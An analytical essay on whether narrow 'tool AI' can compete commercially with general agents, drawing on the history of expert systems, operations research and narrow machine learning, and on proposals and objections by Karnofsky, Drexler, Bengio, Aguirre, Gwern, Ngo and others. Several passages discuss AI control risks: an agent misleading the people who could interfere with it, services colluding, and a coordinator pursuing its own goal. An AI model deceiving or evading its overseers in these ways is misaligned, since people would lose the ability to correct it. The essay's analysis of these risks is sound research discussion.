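# What the Commercial Record of Narrow AI Says About Tool-AI Safety Strategies

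## Narrow tools, general agents and three business records

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that its makers keep under human direction by limiting how many kinds of task it can do, how far it acts on its own, or both. Some people who work on AI safety want societies to build such tools, in forms simple enough to check, instead of general systems that act on their own. Critics answer that the tools will lose in the market to broader, more independent systems. Part of this dispute is about money, and there is evidence on that part from before the dispute began. Companies have sold software that does one kind of job since the 1950s, and the expert systems, operations research and narrow machine learning industries have left a long record of that business.

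### Breadth and autonomy

The phrase "tool AI" conflates generality, the range of tasks a system can do, with autonomy, how far it acts without a person's direction. A narrow system performs one task or a few related tasks. It is bespoke if a supplier builds or heavily adapts it for one customer or site. A general model is a single trained model that people can use for many unrelated tasks. These definitions don't specify how autonomous a system is.

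The word "agent" refers to autonomy, but Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition, even among the leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own steps and tool use. For questions about oversight, it is enough to define an agent as a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps without approval of each one.

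*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades autonomy and generality from 0 to 5. It adapts its autonomy scale from the car industry's levels of driving automation. At A.1, a system does a single task by itself and a person directly oversees the rest. At A.2, it does a range of tasks while the person stays ready to take over. At A.3, it does most of the work but needs a person's input on critical decisions, and at A.4 it does everything, but only in certain circumstances. On the generality scale, G.1 is one speciality, G.2 is a closely related set of tasks, and G.3 is several domains that require different mental abilities.

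| System | Generality | Autonomy | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route optimizer for delivery vans | G.1 | A.1 | Accepts or changes the routes |
| Protein-structure predictor | G.1 | A.1 | Picks the protein, decides what to do with the predicted shape |
| Driverless car (Waymo) | G.2 | A.4 | Names the destination; remote staff help in odd cases |
| Chatbot without tools (ChatGPT-3.5) | G.3 | A.2 | Reads each answer and acts on it, or doesn't |
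| General coding agent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools) | G.3 | A.3 | Sets the job and settles critical points |

The scores for the last three systems come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. They did not score a route optimizer or a protein-structure predictor, but both would fall near the bottom of each scale under their definitions. They rated Claude as a general tool-using assistant, not specifically as a programmer.

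The driverless car is narrower than the chatbot and more autonomous than the coding agent, so a policy that limits breadth would allow it but one that limits autonomy would not. The reverse is true of the chatbot. Advocates of tool AI also sometimes differ on where to draw the lines. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* uses three properties (autonomy, generality and capability) and counts a system as least worrying when it has only one of them: an auction-bidding bot is only autonomous, a small language model only general, and AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, only capable. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave AlphaGo an A.3 for autonomy, the same as the tool-using Claude, because it chooses its moves without anyone's approval. AlphaGo is harmless because its moves affect nothing beyond a Go board.

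The limit on autonomy is also probably the easier of the two for a company to lift, which matters if competitors are lifting theirs. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision separate from ability, and define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their running example keeps the model, the tools and the request the same across levels. At the lowest level, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. Two levels up, the agent plans and carries out the work and comes back to the user with questions. The seller of a chatbot can therefore make it more of an agent by connecting tools and removing approval steps, possibly without training a new model, but the seller of a route optimizer has no comparable way to make it draft contracts.

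By late 2026 the leading general models are sold both as chatbots and as agents. One model can translate a letter or explain a tax form and, given a file system and a browser, can write, run and repair software on jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a scheme for deciding how much autonomy an organization should allow, ranks advanced coding agents as senior operators, a step above data-analysis tools and simpler coding assistants. It separates what an agent can do from what its owner permits, and many firms permit less than the agent could manage. The agents still make mistakes, and methods for keeping them within their instructions are imperfect. Even so, a company choosing a narrow product today could choose a general agent instead, an option no buyer had in 1985 or even in 2015.

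### Verification and validation

Proposals for tool AI often promise that people will be able to verify the tools. Engineers use "verify" in a restricted sense, to mean showing by proof, test or audit that a system meets its written specification. Validation shows that the specification and the system fit the real conditions in which the system will be used. NASA's *Product Validation* describes verification as whether "the product was done right" and validation as whether "the right product was done". It calls for trials in the intended environment, with the actual operators where possible.

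A landing at Warsaw on September 14, 1993 shows how much the two can differ. The Airbus A320's control logic had to keep the braking devices from deploying in the air, so it needed a test for being on the ground. According to the official accident report, in a transcription from the University of Bielefeld (1996), the thrust reversers would deploy only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed. The ground spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift, needed either the same compression or wheels turning faster than 72 knots on both sides. The Lufthansa crew came in fast, in heavy rain, banking to the right against an expected crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 meters along the runway. The left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 meters. Until then the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override them. The aircraft could not stop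 in the remaining 1,275 meters of wet runway and ran off the end into an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

The report named the crew's decisions as the cause, since they could have abandoned the landing, and listed the braking design among the things that affected their actions. The software worked as specified. In *Correctness by Construction*, a safety engineer's post to a specialist mailing list, Daniels (2020) groups Warsaw with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes because in each the code correctly implemented requirements that called for unsafe behavior in a situation nobody had foreseen. Daniels knew of no passenger aircraft lost because software had departed from its requirements. Aviation rules partly explain that pattern. According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011), the guidelines for airborne software concentrate on the correctness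 of the code, while the safety of the requirements is assessed in the analysis of the whole aircraft. A narrow AI tool could likewise be proven to meet its specification and still be wrong for the place where its owner installs it.

### Three industries that sold narrow systems

An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules drawn from human specialists. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed the specialists and wrote down the rules, which a separate inference engine applied. The engine could work forward from known facts to conclusions, or backward from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it, asking the user for any that were missing. Because the program recorded which rules it used, it could display them as an explanation. MYCIN, the best-known research system, advised doctors on antibiotics. Software Memories' *AI memories* reports that most products handled tens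 or hundreds of rules comfortably and only a few systems ran to thousands. Research began at Stanford in the 1960s, and sales grew quickly in the 1980s. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter's annual review, estimated that manufacturers made up 34% of American use, defense and other government agencies 24%, and finance 18%. The newsletter called its own methods "less than scientific", so the ranking of buyers is more reliable than the percentages.

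Operations research uses mathematical models, mainly optimization, to plan and allocate resources. It grew out of British and American military planning around the Second World War. In its classic form, the linear program, the planner chooses quantities x to maximize c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0. For an oil refinery, x might be the barrels of each crude to buy, c the profit on each barrel, and each row of A and b a limit on capacity or fuel quality. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves from corner to corner of the region that the limits allow until no neighboring corner is better. Whole-number choices, such as which crew flies which plane, need a more intensive search. Refiners were among the first commercial buyers, in the 1950s. Airlines, freight carriers, manufacturers and electric utilities followed, and they still buy solver licenses, finished planning applications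 and consulting projects. A solver can often prove that no better plan exists within the model, a strong form of verification that takes unusually little effort, but it can't prove that the model describes the refinery. The solver is also less narrow than it looks, since the same one can schedule nurses or blend gasoline once somebody builds a narrow model for each customer.

Narrow machine learning replaces the interviews and the equations with examples. A developer collects past cases of one task, such as card payments that a bank has marked honest or fraudulent. An algorithm then adjusts the numerical weights θ of a function f to minimize the average error on those cases, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is a payment, yᵢ is the bank's label and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Because nobody writes the rules, developers can't simply read them to check the system, so they usually test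 it on cases held out of training. Banks were early customers and were using neural networks to screen card payments by the early 1990s. Commercial use grew much more after 2012, when deep neural networks began to outperform other methods in image recognition and new companies began selling single-purpose models to hospitals, factories, insurers and advertisers. The protein-structure predictor in the table is also narrow machine learning, though it came out of research. These products need upkeep, the continuing work of keeping a deployed system correct as its domain, data and users change. For example, fraudsters change their habits, so last year's examples become less useful. Expert systems and optimization models also need upkeep, because people have to revise their rules and constraints.

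### What business history can and cannot show

Successful systems are overrepresented in the published record because firms seldom write about the ones they have switched off. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* collected reports of 440 systems in use and described large savings of time, with some tasks shrinking from days to minutes. Those reports don't show how many other systems had been built and abandoned. Gill (1995) used a better design in *Early Expert-Systems*, tracing by telephone what had become of the commercial applications in a catalog compiled in 1987. Most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned by 1992, and about a third were thriving. Even that third may overstate the success rate, because a system had to be visible enough to enter the catalog and somebody had to remember it when Gill called.

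Estimates of adoption vary for similar reasons. LIMSWiki's *Expert system* repeats the claim that two-thirds of the Fortune 500 used the technology in daily business in the 1980s, but *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organizations, found very little use, much of it routine. The two sources cover different countries and may also differ in what they count as "use", since a large company needs only one experimental program in one department to be included in the first count.

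A harder problem is that the early vendors had no general model to compete with. An expert system in 1985 had to beat a human specialist, a manual or an ordinary program. Any success is weak evidence that a narrow product would beat a general model the customer already pays for. The failures are also an imperfect guide, because some early expert systems ran on expensive specialized computers and connected badly to company databases, and those handicaps are gone. Most of these customers wanted cheaper schedules and fewer bad loans, not protection from dangerous AI, so their spending is poor evidence of what people would pay for safety if they came to want it.

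A vendor can also go out of business without its systems failing. Cutter Information Corp. reported that several tool vendors had closed in 1987 and 1988, during the same three years in which the companies using expert systems were growing steadily more confident. A product category can even disappear while the technique spreads. LIMSWiki gives two explanations for why the term "expert system" fell out of use in the 1990s. Either the systems failed to live up to the hype, or rule engines became an ordinary component of business software and the name became unnecessary. SAP and Oracle later built such engines into their products, which fits the second explanation, though this did little for investors in the original firms.

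Three industries that borrowed customers and methods from one another are too few to estimate the probability that tool AI would be profitable. Their histories can still show which costs recurred every year, who kept the savings, and why owners gave up systems that worked. Gill found that most short-lived systems ended because users had not accepted them, their developers had left, the handover to maintenance had gone badly, or the organization's priorities had changed, rather than because of technical or economic failure.

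### Four measures of success

Commercial success can mean four things: the life of the system (how long its owner keeps using it), the life of the vendor (how long it stays in business), the user's profit (what the owner gains after paying for purchase and upkeep), and the seller's profit (what the vendor keeps). A common measure of the seller's profit is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product.

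These records do not always match in practice. Many of the abandoned systems Gill studied had met their economic objectives, so a short life did not mean that the owner had lost money. Sales are not a reliable measure of use either. VP-Expert, the best-selling small expert-system tool of 1989, had sold some 60,000 copies by Cutter Information Corp.'s estimate, but a large portion went to schools. Sellers other than the specialists can also be the ones who profit. In those years, makers of conventional computers credited expert systems with significant hardware sales, while most of the firms that sold the software tools were struggling.

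A contract for a narrow tool can benefit the buyer much more than the seller. Suppose a supplier charges a trucking firm $1 million for a custom scheduler that saves the firm $3 million a year, and spends $900,000 on the engineers who build it. The purchase is excellent for the trucking firm, but the supplier has a gross margin of only 10%, out of which it must pay for sales staff, research and rent. That margin rises steeply if the next customer can use nearly the same software, but not if every depot needs its own model. A customer that gains this much could also hire the engineers itself, and the system may then run for decades without a vendor. A plan that relies on private industry to supply narrow tools therefore needs sellers to earn enough to stay in the market, however useful the tools are to buyers.

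## The case for building narrow, verifiable tools

The main proposals for tool AI were meant to secure the benefits of advanced AI without the danger of losing control of it, and they cover in much less detail who would supply the tools or at what profit. They also differ in what they would limit. Some would restrict only autonomy, so a tool could be as broad and as intelligent as its makers liked. The history of narrow products is a poor guide to tools of that kind.

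### Calculating without acting

Holden Karnofsky drew the distinction between tools and agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), written while he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute was a charity that hoped to make superhuman AI safe by working out which goals to give it. Karnofsky objected that it had overlooked a simpler option, which was to build a tool instead of an agent. Both can start by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool only displays A, along with its likely consequences and the other high-scoring options. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one to a driver, who can change the settings or ignore the route.

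This limits only autonomy. Karnofsky had in mind a "tool-AGI", an artificial general intelligence far more capable than people on every subject, which would only report what it had calculated. His safety argument was that an agent that maximizes P might mislead the people who could interfere with it. A tool is never instructed to raise P in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, although it could still misread a question and rank a bad option first.

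He offered no formal guarantee and distrusted the kind that later advocates wanted. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if an AI's makers let it reshape the world, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that its goals were safe. He pointed to cryptography, where researchers have found security proofs that contained errors or used the wrong definition of security. He preferred to rely on feedback from people who would look at the tool's reasoning, test its suggestions and correct it.

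Karnofsky's economic claim was that practically all software already ran as a tool, so a tool should be the default picture of advanced AI. That was a reasonable description of software in 2012, but a programmer who can leave out the step that executes an action can also put it back. Karnofsky himself expected people to stop reviewing some of a tool's data collection once those reviews had worked well for a while. When others objected that rival teams would build agents to get ahead, he called that choice shortsighted greed and recommended security measures to stop it, but he didn't argue that tools would win the competition.

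### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a much stronger economic argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating text or designing a component. One service would develop new services, so the collection could come to cover almost any task people wanted without a single agent that did everything. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services".

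The limits apply to each service's task and to the resources and information it receives, but not to its knowledge. A translation system may need to know a great deal about medicine and law to translate well, and Drexler considered this compatible with safety as long as its job remained translation. A service can therefore be narrow in use even if its developers trained it on almost everything.

Drexler thought this arrangement safer because a bounded task doesn't require broad goals, and because developers can have competing services check one another's work. He also argued that developers could readily keep several question-answering systems from colluding. He gave no failure rate or proof, and said these measures ease the problem of controlling general agents but don't solve it. The services could help criminals or make dangerous agents easier to build, and he wanted more research on when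 a collection of services might start to behave like an agent.

He was bolder on economics. He argued that agents with general intelligence offer "no compelling value" because customers want services, which separate systems can deliver with no loss of efficiency or generality. He also argued that pressure to improve performance sharpens a system's focus on its task, that human oversight of design work adds value as well as safety, and that competition gives organizations little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. But he allowed that competition might favor systems that give appealing advice over those that give good advice.

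Drexler presented his proposal partly as a description of how the industry already worked, so his forecast does not depend on a law to hold agents back. This makes it more vulnerable to commercial evidence than any of the other proposals. One general model now does many of the jobs he assigned to different services. That counts against his forecast if the services were supposed to be separate because they ran on separately built systems, but it counts for less if a company can sell one broad model as many restricted services.

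### Predicting without pursuing goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, has proposed both weaker agents and a system that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to make an agent less dangerous. Developers can confine its knowledge to one specialty, which limits its general cognitive ability. They can also restrict the actions it can take, or let it plan only a short way ahead so that it cannot work out long, complex schemes.

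Their main proposal, Scientist AI, removes agency and leaves breadth and intelligence unrestricted. It has two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses the theories to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues describe the plan without equations, but the calculation is a standard Bayesian one. For a question x and data D, the probability of an answer y is

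P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, T) · P(T | D)

where the sum runs over the theories T. Each theory makes its own prediction, and the system weights that prediction by how probable the theory is in light of the data.

The same calculation can serve as a guardrail on somebody else's agent. Suppose an agent proposes installing new software at a water plant. The chance of harm is 0.1% under a theory with 90% of the weight and 20% under another theory with the remaining 10%. The combined probability is about 2.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the installation, although it would be allowed under the more probable theory alone. People still have to decide which outcomes count as harm and how much risk they will accept.

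The argument for this system's safety is that it learns to explain events rather than to bring them about as an agent would. Bengio and colleagues propose further precautions to keep it from developing agency, such as fixing the training objective independently of interaction with the real world and asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence. Otherwise, its forecast of an election could help bring about the predicted result. They also claim that more computing power makes the system safer, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it.

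So the guarantee is a probability of harm for each proposed action. In early 2025 this was a research plan, and the probabilities would be only as good as the neural network's approximation of that ideal solution. The guardrail has a commercial advantage over other tools because it can be sold alongside agents rather than having to replace them. But it needs customers who will pay for a second system that sometimes blocks the agent's actions.

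### A failure rate and a reason to believe it

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) defines full AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre would prohibit that combination because it makes humans so effective, and a machine with it could replace them outright.

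Aguirre sets no fixed limit on breadth, autonomy or intelligence alone. Systems with two of these properties would remain legal, with more safeguards than systems with one. A developer could sell an expert adviser on every subject if it took no actions, or a highly skilled, independent machine if it did only one job. Aguirre doesn't claim that every permitted system is harmless, and compares a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

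The essay's chapter on tools, on the Keep The Future Human site, adds two conditions for human control. People must stay closely involved and make the important decisions, and when a system acts by itself, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do. Aguirre observed in March 2025 that most AI systems already kept people involved in this way, but that is less true now that companies sell agents for day-long programming jobs.

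Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a probability of failure together with a reason to believe the figure. Engineers in other dangerous industries already calculate figures such as the mean time between failures and defend them in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer meets half of the requirement by reporting a failure rate of one in a million without evidence, or by describing months of careful testing but being unable to derive a rate from it.

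Verifying a low failure rate can take a lot of testing. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) gives the approved failure rate for jet engines as below 0.0001% per hour, or one in a million. If a system runs for n hours without failing, testers can be 95% confident that its hourly failure rate is below roughly 3/n. They would therefore need about 3 million hours without a failure to support a rate of one in a million, which would take one copy some 340 years or a thousand copies four months. This calculation holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and testers might have to start again after a major update.

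This helps to explain the appeal of mathematical proof. Aguirre suggests proving that a program has a certain property, such as that a person can always shut it down. Engineers can do this now for short programs and simple properties. He hopes AI will make it possible for much larger programs, such as the software "wrapper" around a model, and eventually for models themselves, although he calls the plan very ambitious. Even a complete proof would not give the failure rate in use if the specification was wrong, as it was at Warsaw.

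Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the Future of Life Institute's president, defines tool AI more loosely, as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. His definition doesn't limit breadth or autonomy, and he includes self-driving cars. Because tools are controllable by definition, all the difficulty lies in deciding which products qualify. Tegmark would decide this through national safety standards that require quantitative guarantees for AGI, as regulators already do for drugs and reactors. Companies could sell a general agent that met the standards, and he expects the prospect of profit to make them work harder on control. Until then he sees no need for AGI, which he called "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" at a technology conference in Lisbon, according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024).

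### Tools for the time being

In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technologies, published *AI Pathways*, which describes a scenario where societies build powerful AI with limited agency and still get many of the benefits people expect from AGI. It calls the tools "often narrow in scope", so the scenario limits both breadth and autonomy, though neither strictly. The scenario offers no safety guarantee of its own. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviews with researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits, and they present it as plausible under certain conditions, not as a forecast. Aguirre contributed to it, so it isn't wholly independent support for his view.

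Nearly all the experts they interviewed preferred a future of this kind, at least in the near term. The announcement's author added in a comment that most saw tool AI as an interim solution that would keep open the option of building AGI later, and that they might have answered differently about a permanent arrangement. Aguirre and Tegmark also leave that option open. Keeping it open probably makes the proposal easier to accept, but it could make the tools harder to finance. An investor who expects general agents to become legal in ten years has less reason to fund a narrow product that needs most of that time to pay off.

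The Future of Life Institute has since turned the case into political demands in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The declaration would also require independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable. A follow-up roadmap, *A Better Path*, appeared in May 2026. Its announcement, which the blog Donline (2026) reposted, calls tool AI "economically competitive" but also promises a framework that "creates market incentives for controllable tools over autonomous agents". These statements are compatible if tools become competitive once the makers of agents have to pay for the harm they cause, but harder to reconcile if tools are supposed to be competitive already.

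### What the advocates expect from the market

Aguirre's broadest economic claim is that tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". In support, he notes that people have barely begun to exploit existing systems, and that some of the most capable ones, in areas such as speech, images and scientific prediction, are narrow. Tegmark likewise cites medicine, safer roads, clean energy and customized education, and doubts that AGI would currently add much to what tools can deliver. Both are describing benefits to society, and a supplier may keep very little of those benefits, as with the trucking firm's scheduler.

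Aguirre also expects the AI industry to remain enormous under legal caps on computing power. Smaller models would still need huge amounts of specialized hardware, and software companies would shift their resources toward making those models better, more diverse and more specialized. He thinks there would probably be more room for startups. But in the same essay he attributes the present race to the hope of capturing a large part of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human labor. Investors drawn by that hope won't necessarily put the same money into specialized tools, so the industry could shrink a good deal even if it remained enormous.

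Aguirre proposes composite systems for work that needs breadth. In these systems, several AI components and ordinary programs work together in ways that people can monitor. Some of the components might be opaque, but none would be close to AGI. Only the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable. But someone has to build and maintain the connections between components, and errors accumulate along a chain. If ten components each work correctly 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain works about 90% of the time. A general agent that takes ten steps has the same problem. People can catch mistakes between the stages of a composite system, but paying them adds to its cost.

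Aguirre acknowledges that cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", and that AI would probably still displace many workers over a period of years. He argues that waiting is the better bet, because almost everyone could still enjoy AGI's benefits later, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent. The exceptions include people who die of diseases that AGI might have cured. His answer to whether societies could manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe".

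He also doesn't expect the market to choose tools on its own. He wants caps on computing power, stricter liability for the most dangerous systems, and rules that tighten with risk. He also wants an Apollo-scale government program to fund secure hardware and verification. Tegmark's version depends on legal standards too. Commercial evidence that tools do poorly in an unregulated market would therefore weaken Drexler's argument more than theirs.

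Business records can't settle whether an AI would deceive its owners, or how long it is worth waiting for AGI. They can test these claims:

1. Narrow systems repay their owners for purchase and upkeep, and do so in enough fields to provide most of what people want from AI.
2. Companies that sell narrow systems can earn enough to attract the money that now goes into general models.
3. Several narrow components, with ordinary software to connect them and people to monitor them, can match the range and quality of a general system at a similar cost.
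4. Customers who have access to a general agent still prefer specialized services, as Drexler predicts.
5. Human oversight is valuable enough that firms leave important decisions to people even when no law requires it.
6. Buyers, insurers or governments will pay for a credible failure rate and the evidence behind it.
7. Legal limits can move investment from general agents to tools, without driving it abroad or leading companies to relabel their agents.

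## The economic objections and the positions in between

Critics make two economic objections to tool AI, and each needs different evidence. The autonomy objection is that systems that act on their own will outcompete systems that wait for a person. The generality objection is that one broad system will outcompete a collection of narrow ones. Karnofsky's tool could advise on any subject but never act, so only the autonomy objection applies to it, while both apply to Drexler's bounded services. A fair test of the autonomy objection would compare a firm that keeps its approval steps with a similar firm that drops them, and a fair test of the generality objection would compare broad and narrow products under the same supervision. A buyer who replaces a narrow code checker with a general coding agent changes both autonomy and generality, so the sale is weak evidence for either objection.

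### Agents as cheaper labor

The most detailed argument from autonomy is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that agents win on cost and again on intelligence. The argument about cost has three premises:

1. Customers want results. A driver wants to reach a destination, and good directions are only a means to that.
2. A person who has to approve each step adds delay and wages, and accounts for a growing share of both as the machine improves.
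3. The person also catches fewer mistakes as the machine improves, and eventually introduces more errors than they correct.

He concludes that buyers will choose agents unless the agents are considerably worse at the job.

The claim about delay is an application of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If review takes up a share h of the original time, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster, so the speedup can never exceed 1/h. In Gwern's example, a person who accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system prevents it from running more than twice as fast. The incentive to remove the person also grows as the machine gets faster. Suppose a machine needs nine hours for a job and a reviewer needs one. Dropping the review saves 10% of the time. Once the machine is 100 times faster, its part takes about five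 minutes, and dropping the review makes the whole job 12 times faster.

His evidence on accuracy comes from "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the programs and picked among their suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, and the human players now mostly prepare openings.

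Trading and chess are unusually favorable examples for the case for agents. Microseconds can determine who profits from a trade, and the owner of a chess program soon learns whether it played well and loses only a game if it didn't. A refinery that plans its crude purchases once a month loses little by waiting an hour for a review, and a bad plan could cost it far more than the reviewer's wages. Gwern also cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost heavily when its automated trading went wrong, to show that fast traders can't have many overseers, but an owner could equally take that case as a reason to hire more. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

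Agents also have an advantage of scale. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in each room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They call the decision between tools and agents a "false choice" because they think somebody will build the agents anyway. They work for a company that develops automation, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. Their example also leaves out prices, and the robots have the advantage only if they cost less than the cleaners. Gwern gives a real example in which people are the bottleneck, since the US Air Force has found it extremely difficult to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones.

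AI companies have bet on agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to user demand and investor excitement. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicting that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. Such statements are good evidence of what suppliers wanted to sell, but they don't show that customers profited from removing approval steps.

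### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern puts more weight on the argument from intelligence. A system learns faster if it can choose its own data. Suppose it has to find the setting, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which a machine starts to fail. To locate it within a margin ε, the system needs on the order of 1/ε randomly chosen examples, but only about log₂(1/ε) if it can choose each trial and halve the remaining range every time. For a margin of one-thousandth, that is roughly 1,000 trials against 10. Systems also do better when they can use more computation on hard cases, and when they can experiment. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game had contained.

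He adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so behave as a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back and enough time to benefit from its exploration. It also compares ideal systems and leaves out what each one costs to train and check.

Much of what Gwern counts as agency happens inside a computer before there is a customer, such as selecting training images or choosing which part of a sentence to give more attention. Karnofsky and Aguirre don't object to this. For example, a company could train a Go program by self-play and sell it as an adviser that only suggests moves. Gwern's argument is more of a problem for Bengio's Scientist AI, because Bengio and colleagues want to fix its training objective independently of any interaction with the real world.

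The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes an intermediate position in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). He compares a language model to a forklift, which has no aims of its own but lets its driver lift more than a champion weightlifter. He thinks a model can likewise supply intelligence to a person or to an artificial agent. He wrote that developers had used 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5 to train it to predict the next piece of text, and that only a small amount of further training turned it into a chatbot. He expected this split to continue because a model that needs trillions of small adjustments can't wait for the result of a real action before each one.

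Barak does not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits as agents, so he does not answer the argument about cost. His position also gives little protection against drift toward autonomy. If most of the intelligence is in a predictor, anyone with access to it can build an agent cheaply, and Barak expects many competing agents to share such models. He says only that such a world would differ from one with a single dominant agent, and might not be safer.

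OpenAI's own figures now allow a partial test. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of the company's models before any further training in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next, so a lower number means better prediction. Pachocki agrees with Barak that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor. But his figures show little improvement in prediction between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and from reasoning models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* likewise traces 18 months of gains to work on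 a single base model, much of it reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success.

The evidence from that period supports Gwern, but the evidence from 2026 is more favorable to Barak. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the rates may not hold for other kinds of text. Reinforcement learning may also be an inefficient way to improve models, as the philosopher Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. However, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data behind this kind of estimate thin.

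Barak's 99.9% no longer describes where a current model's abilities come from, because reinforcement learning now contributes too much. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, skills that customers pay for. A developer who gave it up would probably fall behind, but one who used it and then sold a product that asks permission would not, at least in intelligence.

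### One system or many

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, presented Drexler with a dilemma in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). If a company builds powerful services, each one is hard to make safe, but if it builds weak ones, it will struggle to combine them into anything that competes with a unified agent.

The first objection to weak services is that many complex tasks don't divide into separate parts. Ngo gave the example of the essay he was writing, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, draw on years of background knowledge and revise that impression as he went. He couldn't see how several services would share that work. When a task can be divided, people have to specify what each part does and how the parts connect, and systems that learned their own internal structure were already outperforming systems that people had designed. Different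 tasks also require the same mental abilities, so an owner can train them once in a single system instead of again for each task.

The danger of powerful services is clearest in the one that coordinates the others. To assign work for arbitrary jobs, it would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow long plans. If it pursued a goal, it could use every other service to achieve it. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too. In that case, he wrote, their real disagreement is over how competitive the divided version would be. Commercial evidence is relevant here because competitiveness depends on cost and quality. Like Drexler, Ngo expected services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single superhuman system existed.

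Before he co-wrote the essay on automation, Matthew Barnett revised Drexler's model to fit what had happened since 2019. Developers had stopped training a new model for each task and instead trained one large model on general data, then adapted it. In Barnett's illustration, each separate system costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion for each task. One task costs the same either way, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion with separate systems and about $1 trillion with a shared model.

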